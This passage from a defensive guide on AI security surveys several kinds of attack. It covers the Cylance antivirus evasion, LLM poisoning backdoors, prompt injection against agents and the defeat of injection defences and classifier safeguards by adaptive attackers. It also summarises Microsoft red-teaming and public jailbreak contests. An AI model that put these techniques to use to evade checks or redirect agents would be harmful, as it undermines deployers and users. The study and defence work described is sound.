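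Raff and colleagues use the formula to rate types of attack for an average company. They consider evasion realistic if the attacker has partial or little knowledge of the model. They call the leaking of personal data solvable because a deployer can add calibrated random noise to the results, a technique known as differential privacy. They think copying a model is rarely worth the effort and poisoning is unrealistic. They rate any attack that needs complete knowledge of the model as impractical. These ratings are the researchers' judgement, not measurements.

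They then go through eight published cases, most from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Two of these show where a robust model would and would not have helped.

### Cylance: a model every customer could study

CylancePROTECT is an antivirus product that uses a neural network to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how researchers at a small security firm, who said they were no experts in AI, got almost any malware past it:

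1. They switched on the product's detailed log, which showed a score for every file, from −1000 for the most malicious to +1000 for the most harmless. Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852 after they had changed one byte of it.
2. The model came with the product as an encrypted file. They wrote a small program that loaded the file through Cylance's own code and returned a score, so they could test as many files as they liked on their own computer.
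3. They found that the model used 7,000 features of a file, and that many of these depended only on which strings of text the file contained.
4. They found a list of exceptions for programs that the main model had presumably misjudged. One was an online game. They guessed that Cylance had retrained the model to accept the game, and that the model now favoured its strings.
5. They bought the game, extracted about 5 MB of strings and added them to the end of Mimikatz. The score rose to 999.

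They later cut the strings to 60 KB. The method worked on all the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public vulnerability notice, gives Cylance's own figure for the success rate as 50%. It adds that the attack would take little effort at either rate, since an attacker only has to append text to the malware.

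Raff and colleagues consider robust training one of the few workable answers for antivirus companies, because they sell to home users and anyone can buy a copy to study. Account checks and query limits, which hindered spammers at Facebook, don't help when the attacker does all the testing offline. Yet Raff and colleagues rate attacks that require complete knowledge of the model, as this one does, as impractical. They reasoned that attackers usually get such knowledge by breaking in, and that an attacker who has broken in has easier options. But when a deployer ships its model to customers, an attacker can get that knowledge by buying the product.

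There was also no obviously easier way to evade the antivirus software. Raff and colleagues say that malware authors can do so more simply with packers, tools that disguise a program's contents. Skylight found packers more troublesome because they unpack the program in stages and can cause compatibility problems, whereas the same block of text worked on one program after another.

BlackBerry announced a fix three days after the disclosure. The fix added tamper checks to the feature-extraction software, changed the model to detect when a few features had too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Removing features involves the same trade-off as the robust model, on a smaller scale, since it gives up signals that were useful until someone faked them. CERT/CC expected that attackers could still evade detection by manipulating the remaining features, and advised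 customers to add other layers of detection, such as on their mail servers. According to Skylight Cyber, the bypass still worked on the home edition on September 7, seven weeks after the disclosure. BlackBerry told the researchers that it had fixed the business edition.

### A tax fraud that got past face recognition

Only one of the eight cases involved criminals attacking a system for money. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that a group in Shanghai registered shell companies on a government platform and issued fake tax invoices to clients. Raff and colleagues write that the group obtained $77 million, but the newspaper gives 500 million yuan ($76.2 million) as the value of the invoices, not the amount the group made.

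To register a company, a person had to pass a face check on a phone. 兰 (2021), in *人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, describes how the group got past this check. They bought high-resolution photographs and identity details of other people for 30 yuan each. An app turned each photograph into a video of the person nodding, blinking and opening their mouth, the movements such checks use to confirm that a person is live. A modified phone then sent the video to the platform instead of the camera's picture. One suspect said the price for getting past a face check was 25 to 300 yuan. 袁 (2021) reports that those involved faced criminal liability for infringing citizens' personal information.

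A robust model would have made no difference, because the face in the video belonged to the person whose identity the group was using and the model matched it correctly. The mistake was to trust video from a phone the group controlled. Raff and colleagues would have used fingerprints or, better, had people register in person and receive a cryptographic key. The key is safer because someone who can replace a phone's camera feed may also be able to replace its fingerprint reading.

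Face recognition can also fail in the way that robust training addresses. 兰 describes researchers who used a single photograph to design a pair of glasses that fooled the model. With the glasses, the researchers unlocked 19 smartphone models in 15 minutes, and got into more than ten financial and government apps. The fraudsters did not need the glasses, as they had a method that cost a few dollars.

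Replacing the camera feed still worked years later. *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the red team of iProov, a company that sells identity checks, used widely available face-swapping and virtual-camera software to pass the check for a live person in a test environment.

### Cheaper measures

Raff and colleagues propose several measures that reduce the attack share $p$ without changing the model. Each makes more work for the deployer or its users.

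A deployer can defend against poisoning by cryptographically signing each training example together with its label. If anyone later changes either, the signature no longer matches. An attacker then has to tamper with the data before it is signed, or get hired as a labeller and submit wrong labels without being noticed. Having several people label each example makes the second route harder. In both cases the attacker can affect only new data, so the deployer can go back to an earlier version.

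A deployer can defend against evasion by restricting who gets predictions, for instance by requiring a credit card or an access key. This only helps if getting past the barrier takes more work or carries more risk than attacking the model. Hand-written rules can also serve as a barrier if they are not easy to get around.

Regular retraining limits how long an attack works, because an input that fools this quarter's model may not fool the next one. Retraining helps less when the new model ships with the product, as Cylance's did, because attackers can begin studying it on the day of release.

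Raff and colleagues recommend random audits to every deployer, whether or not it fears attack. Experts carefully check a random sample of the model's predictions, which gives the deployer an upper limit for $p$. If an audit of 300 predictions finds no attacks, $p$ is below 1% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 predictions, again with no attacks found. If an attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, even a $p$ of 0.1% would justify giving up 8.6 points of accuracy, so a bank needs a much larger audit than a shop sorting its mail. The experts must also be able to recognise an attack.

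Raff and colleagues do recommend robust models for organisations whose systems offer attackers a high reward, such as banks, for those that supply models to other companies, and for governments and their suppliers. They advise starting with a risk assessment, so that only the models most at risk are hardened, since hardening is expensive. They also expect attacking models to become the easiest way to attack companies as they fix their other weaknesses, and advise every company to include robustness in its long-term plans.

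### How often attackers have the access that papers assume

The ratings by Raff and colleagues depend on what an average company lets outsiders do. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed people who build machine learning systems about this for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024). Between April and July 2023, they recruited 271 practitioners through social media, online communities and personal contacts. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, including whether a third party could reach the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs. In total, 201 people answered every question.

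| Attack | What an outsider must be able to reach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion without a copy of the model | Inputs | 34.6% |
| Evasion with a copy of the model | Inputs and the model itself | 4.1% |
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Planting and using a backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |

The figures broadly support Raff and colleagues. Outsiders can often send inputs to a model but seldom have a copy of it. Research papers also tend to assume a different number of queries from what deployers allow. Among evasion attacks that work without a copy and need a limited number of queries, most took between 100 and 1,000, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about as many set no limit. Respondents who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders less access, so these settings probably depend more on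 what the product needs than on any plan to defend it.

Grosse and colleagues grouped clients with employees rather than with third parties. A company like Cylance, whose paying customers all receive the model, could therefore answer that no third party has access to it. The 4.1% probably underestimates the share of models an attacker could obtain. The answers are also self-reported, most respondents worked for companies based in Europe or North America, and the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. The researchers did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so the survey is of little help to a deployer that connects a rented language model to its mailbox.

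The 6.6% figure for training data understates the opportunities for poisoning in another way. More than 40% of respondents who kept their final training data closed had taken some of it from public sources, where an outsider could have altered it first. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned a third party's model (trained it further on their own data) and would inherit any backdoor already in it.

### Poisoning with a few hundred documents

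Raff and colleagues called poisoning unrealistic for three reasons: it often failed in thorough tests, deployers could check where their data came from, and an attacker who had to change a large amount of data could use the time better elsewhere. The last reason fitted the research of the time. Of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10% to 30% of the training data.

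For large language models, that assumption turned out to be wrong. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a passage of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

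The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 documents, it rose by more than 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect, even though the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

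The researchers found the same pattern with other backdoors. They continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger made it switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The fine-tuned model still refused without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would probably have missed the backdoor.

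Anthropic is cautious about what this means in practice. Gibberish does little damage, and earlier work had found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or switch off safety training. Nobody knew whether the pattern would hold for models larger than 13 billion parameters. An attacker also has to get the documents into the training set, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle, and the backdoor has to survive later training. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, and how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data.

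So the amount of data is no longer a good reason to dismiss poisoning, at least for language models. A company that trains on its own closed records still has some protection, because attackers have difficulty getting their data in. It has much less when strangers write the training data. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which Raff and colleagues mention, learned directly from Twitter users, who soon had it posting racist messages. No one at Microsoft reviewed what Tay had learned before it was used in live posts.

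Robust training does not solve this problem, because it prepares a model for altered inputs and a backdoor comes from the training data. Signatures do not solve it if the text was poisoned before the deployer collected it. An online shop that fine-tunes its assistant on past customer chats faces a risk similar to Microsoft's with Tay, since one person with a script could write several hundred of those chats. The shop can limit how many examples it takes from any one account, have someone review each new version before release, and keep the previous version in case it needs to switch back.

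## How Microsoft's red team assesses an AI product

A deployer can only weigh attacks it has thought of. To find others, it can use a red team, a group paid to attack a system so that the owner can fix the weaknesses they find. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's work since 2021. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, some of them bare models and others complete applications.

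The paper is Microsoft's account of its own work. It describes five operations in some detail but gives no figures for how many flaws the team found or missed, or how many Microsoft fixed. It is therefore more useful for learning how to carry out an assessment than for judging how well assessments work.

### The parts of an attack

The team breaks each attack down into five parts:

- System: the whole model or application under test.
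- Actor: the person the testers are imitating.
- Tactics and techniques: the stages of the attack and the method used at each stage. Reconnaissance is a tactic, and scanning a network is a technique. Testers also record the procedure, the exact steps needed to repeat the attack.
- Weakness: the flaw that makes the attack possible.
- Impact: the harm that results.

An attack may exploit several weaknesses, and each weakness may need more than one fix. The red team reports what it finds and leaves the fixes to the product's developers.

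The actor can be an ordinary user as well as an attacker. In one operation, testers posed as people in distress while chatting with a chatbot, including someone who had lost a loved one and someone who spoke of self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They sent each request 50 times and recorded the gender of the people in the pictures.

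Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when a user gets it by accident than when someone deliberately obtains it. A person who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice knows how it came about, but a person in distress who receives it by accident may follow it. Measures against attackers, such as closing accounts, do not protect these accidental recipients. An online shop's assistant could similarly harm a customer by giving a wrong answer about an allergy.

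### Working back from the harm

The team starts with the harm a product could cause, because testers who start from a list of attacks may find problems that matter little in practice. The harm depends on what the product can do and where people use it. A model that summarises patient records can do far more damage than the same model helping someone write a story. A model's abilities also determine which tests are worthwhile. Some large models can read instructions in base64, an encoding that turns data into a string of letters and digits, but testing a small model with encoded requests is not useful if it can't read them.

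Microsoft also advises teams, in its general guidance on threat modelling, to write down what the system must never do. For the shop, one entry would be paying a refund to a stranger.

Next, the testers work back from the harm to the people who could cause it and the paths they could take, only some of which go through the language model. A stranger might get a refund by emailing instructions to the assistant, by taking over a customer's account, or by finding the refund tool's address and calling it directly. An employee might change a help page that the assistant reads.

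The team tries the simplest attacks first. Bullwinkel and colleagues found, as did Apruzzese and colleagues in a phishing study they cite, that basic methods often work as well as methods that use gradients, and sometimes better. Basic methods also take far less computing, and testers can combine them. In one operation, testers wrote all the prompts by hand. They first used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of an application's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

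A single failed attempt proves little, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt produces a harmful reply 2% of the time, a tester who sends it 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT can automate this work by varying a prompt, running known attacks and having another model score the replies. Automatic scoring works well for simple matters such as hate speech, but the team relies on human experts to assess replies on subjects such as medicine.

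### Two cases

Two of the published operations show how different the weaknesses can be:

| | Vision model | Video application |
|---|---|---|
| System | A model that takes an image and text and replies in text | An application that processes videos with generative AI |
| Actor | A user seeking illegal content | A user attacking the service |
| Tactics and techniques | Get access to the model, then get past its refusals with instructions in an image | Scan the services behind the application, upload a specially made file, then gain higher privileges |
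| Weakness | Insufficient safety training | An outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program |
| Impact | Help with illegal activities | Access to internal resources |

The vision model usually refused harmful requests that were typed, but often complied when the same kind of request appeared in an image. A tester who tried only typed requests would have rated the model much safer than it was.

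The video application was vulnerable to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request to an address the attacker chooses. Because the request comes from inside the company's network, it can reach machines that outsiders can't. Here, an attacker could trigger the request by uploading a malicious video file. The developers updated FFmpeg to remove the known flaw and moved it to an isolated environment without network access to limit the damage if FFmpeg has another flaw.

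The flaw in the video application did not depend on the model, so a test that only sent prompts to the model would have missed it. Testing only the model can also produce false alarms, since a jailbreak that works on the model alone may fail in a product that filters the input first.

### Repeated attack and repair

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend break-fix cycles, in which the red team attacks the product, the developers repair it, and the red team attacks again, until the product withstands a wide range of attacks. Microsoft did this with its Phi-3 language models. In each round, according to *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024), the developers put together new training data, trained the model further, ran standard safety tests and had the red team look for remaining weaknesses. The models produced much less harmful content afterwards, but they still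 had the basic limitations of other language models. Repairs can also create new weaknesses, which is another reason to test again.

The paper's last lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. One reason is the theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. Training can make that prompt harder to find but can't rule it out. The realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker gains from it. According to the paper, jailbreaking most models still cost little in January 2025.

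The paper is more hopeful about prompt injection, which it expects to become less of a problem, as buffer overflows have. A buffer overflow is a flaw that lets an attacker write data past the end of a program's allotted memory. Buffer overflows were a major problem in the early 2000s and still occur, but several layers of defence now stop most of them. The comparison may be too optimistic, because programmers can avoid most buffer overflows by using a language that checks memory limits, and David C argues that language models have no comparable fix.

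If the work never ends, a deployer has to decide when a product is good enough to release. Having two teams test the same version separately can help. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The first team has then found two-thirds of the second team's flaws. If it has also found about two-thirds of all flaws, there are about 30 in total, and the teams together have found 25. The real total is probably higher, because both teams tend to miss the flaws that are hard to find.

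### Threat modelling with STRIDE

A red team needs something to attack. Threat modelling can start earlier, when the product is still a design. The best-known method is STRIDE, a checklist that originated at Microsoft and has been in use for more than 25 years. Its name comes from six kinds of threat:

| Threat | What it undermines | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger writes from a forged customer address |
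| Tampering | Integrity | Someone alters a help page that the assistant reads |
| Repudiation | Proof of who did what | A customer denies having asked for a refund, and there is no log |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The assistant sends an order history to the wrong person |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of long emails use up the budget for the language model |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A stranger's email sets off the refund tool |

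The analyst draws a diagram of the system's processes, data stores, data flows and outside parties, then considers which threats apply to each. *TRACE* (2026), a paper that compares such methods, notes that the list of threats quickly becomes very long, and that STRIDE doesn't rank them or include who the actor is in its categories. The chatbot user in distress doesn't fit any of STRIDE's six categories.

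STRIDE can also miss attacks specific to machine learning. Adam Shostack, a threat-modelling consultant, wrote in *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that analysts would need special training to find adversarial examples with STRIDE. His post welcomed Microsoft's first guidance on machine learning, including the 2019 guide by Marshall and colleagues, but made several criticisms of it.

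The guidance lacked diagrams of the systems it discussed. In one of its examples, an attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model detects disease in a healthy patient, supposedly without any special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and pointed out that the attacker would need write access to the clinic's image store to put the altered image back. Shostack also found the guidance too focused on review questions, which suggested a check at the end of a project. Shostack would have reworded them for the design stage, for example by changing "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" to "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?" The guidance also barely covered bias. The red team's later work covers it, as in the test of the image generator, but that work still happens after there is a product to test.

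In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues tried three newer threat-modeling methods on a small firm's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. The system's diagram had 46 elements, so asking about all six STRIDE threats for each would mean 276 questions. The researchers checked the results against a list of ten common risks of language model applications, nine of which applied to this system. The method based on STRIDE covered three of the nine but missed prompt injection, an obvious threat to a system that reads emails from outside the firm. The other two methods covered the same three risks and prompt injection.

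All three methods missed the remaining five risks, which included compromised suppliers, leaks of the system prompt, and giving the model more power than it needs. In the shop, the assistant's access to the refund tool would be an example of the last risk. The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which risks, but the result suggests that a deployer shouldn't rely on one checklist.

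Shostack's *PHANTOM-B* (2026) offers an equivalent of STRIDE for language models. An earlier step is to establish how the organisation runs its model. *Strategy for threat modeling AI*, on Shostack's blog, distinguishes between training a model, operating someone else's, and calling one over a programming interface. The email firm called a model over an interface, which may be why its developers gave lower marks to a method that deals at length with attacks on the model itself.

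### Why companies skip assessments

In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through a freelancing website. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning. Only one had tested a model for such attacks before release, and none monitored for them afterwards.

Often nobody was responsible for protecting the model. Some interviewees assumed that the security team would do it, but they rarely worked with that team. Deadlines left little time, specialists were expensive, and a bank would not accept a less accurate model. Others misjudged the threat. One interviewee, whose company let clients query its model through an API, thought an attacker would have to break into the company's servers to use adversarial examples. The interviews covered predictive models and took place before most companies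 had language model products, so the figures may be out of date.

More recent interviews suggest that some companies do test, but too late and with too little freedom. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who worked on or closely with red teams for generative AI. Testing often began only after the software was finished, when repairs were expensive and could delay the release. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the tester should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team got into the internal systems of a weather-forecasting product. The defenders had no way to fix the flaw, and managers ordered the team to stop attacking.

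Some tests were little more than a formality. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make a government chatbot repeat them. Such a test may satisfy a regulator, but it would not find a flaw like the one in the video application. The sample is small and covers one country, but Shostack had warned about late testing in 2020.

The seven developers at the email firm said that templates, a short training session and a link to their existing task tracker would get them to use threat modelling. They had read a report on the three methods without trying them, so these are first impressions. Still, the requests are easy to meet, and giving a task a named owner also addresses the problem of nobody being responsible.

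### Assessing agents

Agents need broader tests because they take actions and can carry information from one step to the next. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced a list of ways in which agents can fail, based largely on interviews and predictions. After a year of attacking agents in use, the red team added seven more, which Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) describes:

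- Supply chain compromise: a plug-in or tool description from outside contains instructions that change what the agent does, without any malicious code.
- Goal hijacking: instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal.
- False authority between agents: a compromised agent claims permissions it doesn't have, and the agent coordinating the work doesn't check.
- Visual attacks: an agent that operates a computer screen reads text that is too small for a person to notice.
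- Session contamination: material introduced early in a session affects later steps, although no single step looks suspicious.
- Plug-in abuse: an attacker exploits the protocols that connect agents to tools, for example with a malicious server that overrides a trusted one.
- Disclosure of capabilities: the agent reveals its tools, the structure of its system prompt or the rules for when it must ask permission.

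Many of the team's most damaging attacks depended on disclosed information, which the testers could often get just by asking. The testers succeeded most often at bypassing the step where a person approves the agent's actions. Microsoft describes frequencies only as "high" or "very high", without counts, so the ranking is hard to check.

Testing the model alone doesn't reveal several of these failures, because the harm builds up over many steps. Microsoft advises testers to run complete tasks. For the shop, this means following a hostile email from the inbox to the refund tool, then checking whether anything from it affects the next customer's request. Microsoft also recommends an inventory of everything the agent uses, including prompt templates and tool descriptions. Deployers should lock each component to a specific version and treat tool descriptions as carefully as code, since changing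 one sentence in a description can change what the agent does.

Microsoft has also begun to involve universities, independent researchers and regional experts through an alliance described in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). These outsiders may notice problems that the company's own staff overlook.

A model can also be compromised before the deployer receives it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned training data or a poisoned model file can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Even a test of complete tasks can miss such a backdoor, so the deployer also needs to check where the model and its training data came from and limit what the agent's code can access.

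## Tests of defences against attackers who adapt

Limiting what an agent can access is part of a broader approach to defence. It starts from a system's attackability, meaning how easily and at what cost someone can make the system do what its deployer does not want. Published defences have failed against adaptive attackers, who know of a defence and change their attack to get around it. A deployer cannot count on its own defence to hold, so it should plan for a successful attack and limit what that attack can reach.

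How strong the argument is depends on how often defences fail and how much work it takes to break them.

### Twelve defences tested again

Developers often test a defence for language models on a fixed list of attacks that worked on earlier models. A good result may only mean that the defence copes with that list. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, took 12 defences, most of which had stopped nearly everything in their developers' own tests, and attacked each one with methods adapted to it. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations. They chose four kinds of defence:

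- Prompting: the deployer marks the text that the model should trust, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, or adds a specially optimised instruction.
- Training: the developer trains the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering: a separate model blocks text that looks like an attack.
- Secret checks: the system runs a hidden test that should come out differently if the text contains an injection.

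Every attack repeated the same loop of writing candidate texts, seeing how the system responded, and writing new candidates based on the most promising ones. In the search attack, a language model wrote the candidates and had up to 800 queries for each scenario. In the reinforcement learning attack, the researchers also kept retraining the attacking model on its own results, with 32 sessions of five attempts per target. The researchers used gradients against only one defence. More than 500 people also attacked the systems through an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

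Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles things like email, calendars and chat messages. The table shows results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. "Fixed attack" is AgentDojo's standard attack text, and the search columns give the share of scenarios in which the program found a working attack.

| Defence | Gemini, fixed attack | Gemini, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search | Ordinary tasks Gemini completed |
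|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting (prompting) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompting) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 58% |

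The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of the scenarios. A deployer who relied on the fixed attack alone would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection. With Gemini, PIGuard was the most effective defence against the search, but the agent then completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks.

Defences based on training did no better. Attacks using reinforcement learning beat StruQ and Circuit Breakers in every case tested. A third defence, MetaSecAlign, let through 2% of fixed attacks but 96% of adapted ones.

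Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless request and raises an alarm if the agent calls the same tools again. On a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about MELON, and in 95% when the researchers told it how MELON worked.

People and the search program both attacked 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. These figures compare hundreds of people with a single run of the program. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the program did better than the other two.

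Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks generous conditions. For example, their search program received the filters' confidence scores, which a deployer can keep private. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, and did not measure how hard it was to break. They expect that a larger budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini in most scenarios, but they did not test this.

They also left out "plan-then-execute" designs, in which the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted text. The attack would have failed against these designs in most of the scenarios, because the injected text arrives too late to change the plan. These designs suit only some tasks, since an assistant often has to read an email to find out what to do. They still fit the argument from attackability well, because they limit what an injection can do without having to recognise it.

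### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

The second experiment tested models as agents, mostly without added defences of this kind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan held from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and leading AI companies. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models. In one of the 44 scenarios, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and instructions to look up only the current user's. Contestants had to get it to reveal someone else's record. An automated judge scored the attempts, and human experts settled appeals.

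The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (roughly 3.4%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded repeatedly against every model. Success rates were higher when counted per session. Direct attacks through the chat succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, and indirect attacks, through content the agent read, succeeded in 27.1%. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. The direct and indirect scenarios were not identical, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an online shop should worry more about what its assistant reads than about what customers type into the chat.

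Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one query per scenario, the attacks worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten queries, they worked in nearly all scenarios for most models. An attacker with a good collection of attacks can therefore succeed quickly, but a beginner would need much longer. Many attacks also needed little adapting. One template, with only the goal changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

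A later contest, reported by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, set a harder task. Contestants had to make an agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, keep the user from noticing it in the agent's reply. Over about three weeks, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound for single-message attacks.

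### What a low success rate means

A rate of 0.5% sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. The table also includes the lowest and highest rates from the 2026 contest.

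| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The difference between models still matters. An attacker needs 8 attempts for an even chance of success if the success rate per attempt is 8.5%, and 139 if it is 0.5%. The extra attempts give a deployer more time to notice the suspicious emails and block the sender, although the sender can switch to a new address.

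Real attempts are seldom independent. An average of 1% could mean that one scenario in a hundred fails every time and the other 99 never fail. The formula would then greatly exaggerate the risk in those 99, where an attacker would never succeed however many attempts they made.

It can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from their failures. One of the secret checks, Data Sentinel, at first stopped everything the reinforcement learning attack produced. Once the attacking model had found a few texts that partly worked, it quickly refined them into a reliable attack. Dziemian and colleagues found that total successes rose roughly in line with the number of attempts. But their totals combine hundreds of people and were disproportionately influenced by a few skilled contestants, so the average is a poor guide to what one expert could do.

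Deployers that rent the same model also share its weaknesses. According to *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacks that worked on the more robust models in the 2026 contest often worked on weaker ones too, but attacks that worked on weaker models seldom worked on more robust ones. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on one company's assistant and succeed against another's on the first attempt.

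### Defences that made attacks harder

Anthropic's classifier safeguards are the best evidence that not all defences fail. These are separate models that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original version, in which one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's answer as it appeared. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block.

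*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got round this version. They scattered a harmful request across a longer text, or had the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the question. Under two attacks that used such disguises, Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% and 49%, so an attacker would also have received worse answers.

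The newer versions classify the answer together with the question. To save computing, the latest one starts with a very lightweight check of the model's internal activity in every conversation and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic offered rewards for attacks that would get the model to answer eight forbidden questions. It counted a weakness as high-risk if one attack got the model to answer more than five of them in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

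| Version | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts | Computing cost (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100 |
| One classifier for question and answer | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28 |
| Latest version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the latest version, and none found an attack that got answers to all eight questions. In normal use, this version refused 0.05% of requests. The filters that Nasr and colleagues tested interfered far more with ordinary work.

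Testers found too few weaknesses to establish how much better the latest version is. At the original version's rate, they would have found three or four on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Skilled attackers can also do better than paid volunteers. Experts outside the reward programme broke the two-stage version completely, though Cunningham and colleagues note that this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, UK AISI announced a fully automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers, which had failed completely only once in more than 3,700 hours of human testing.

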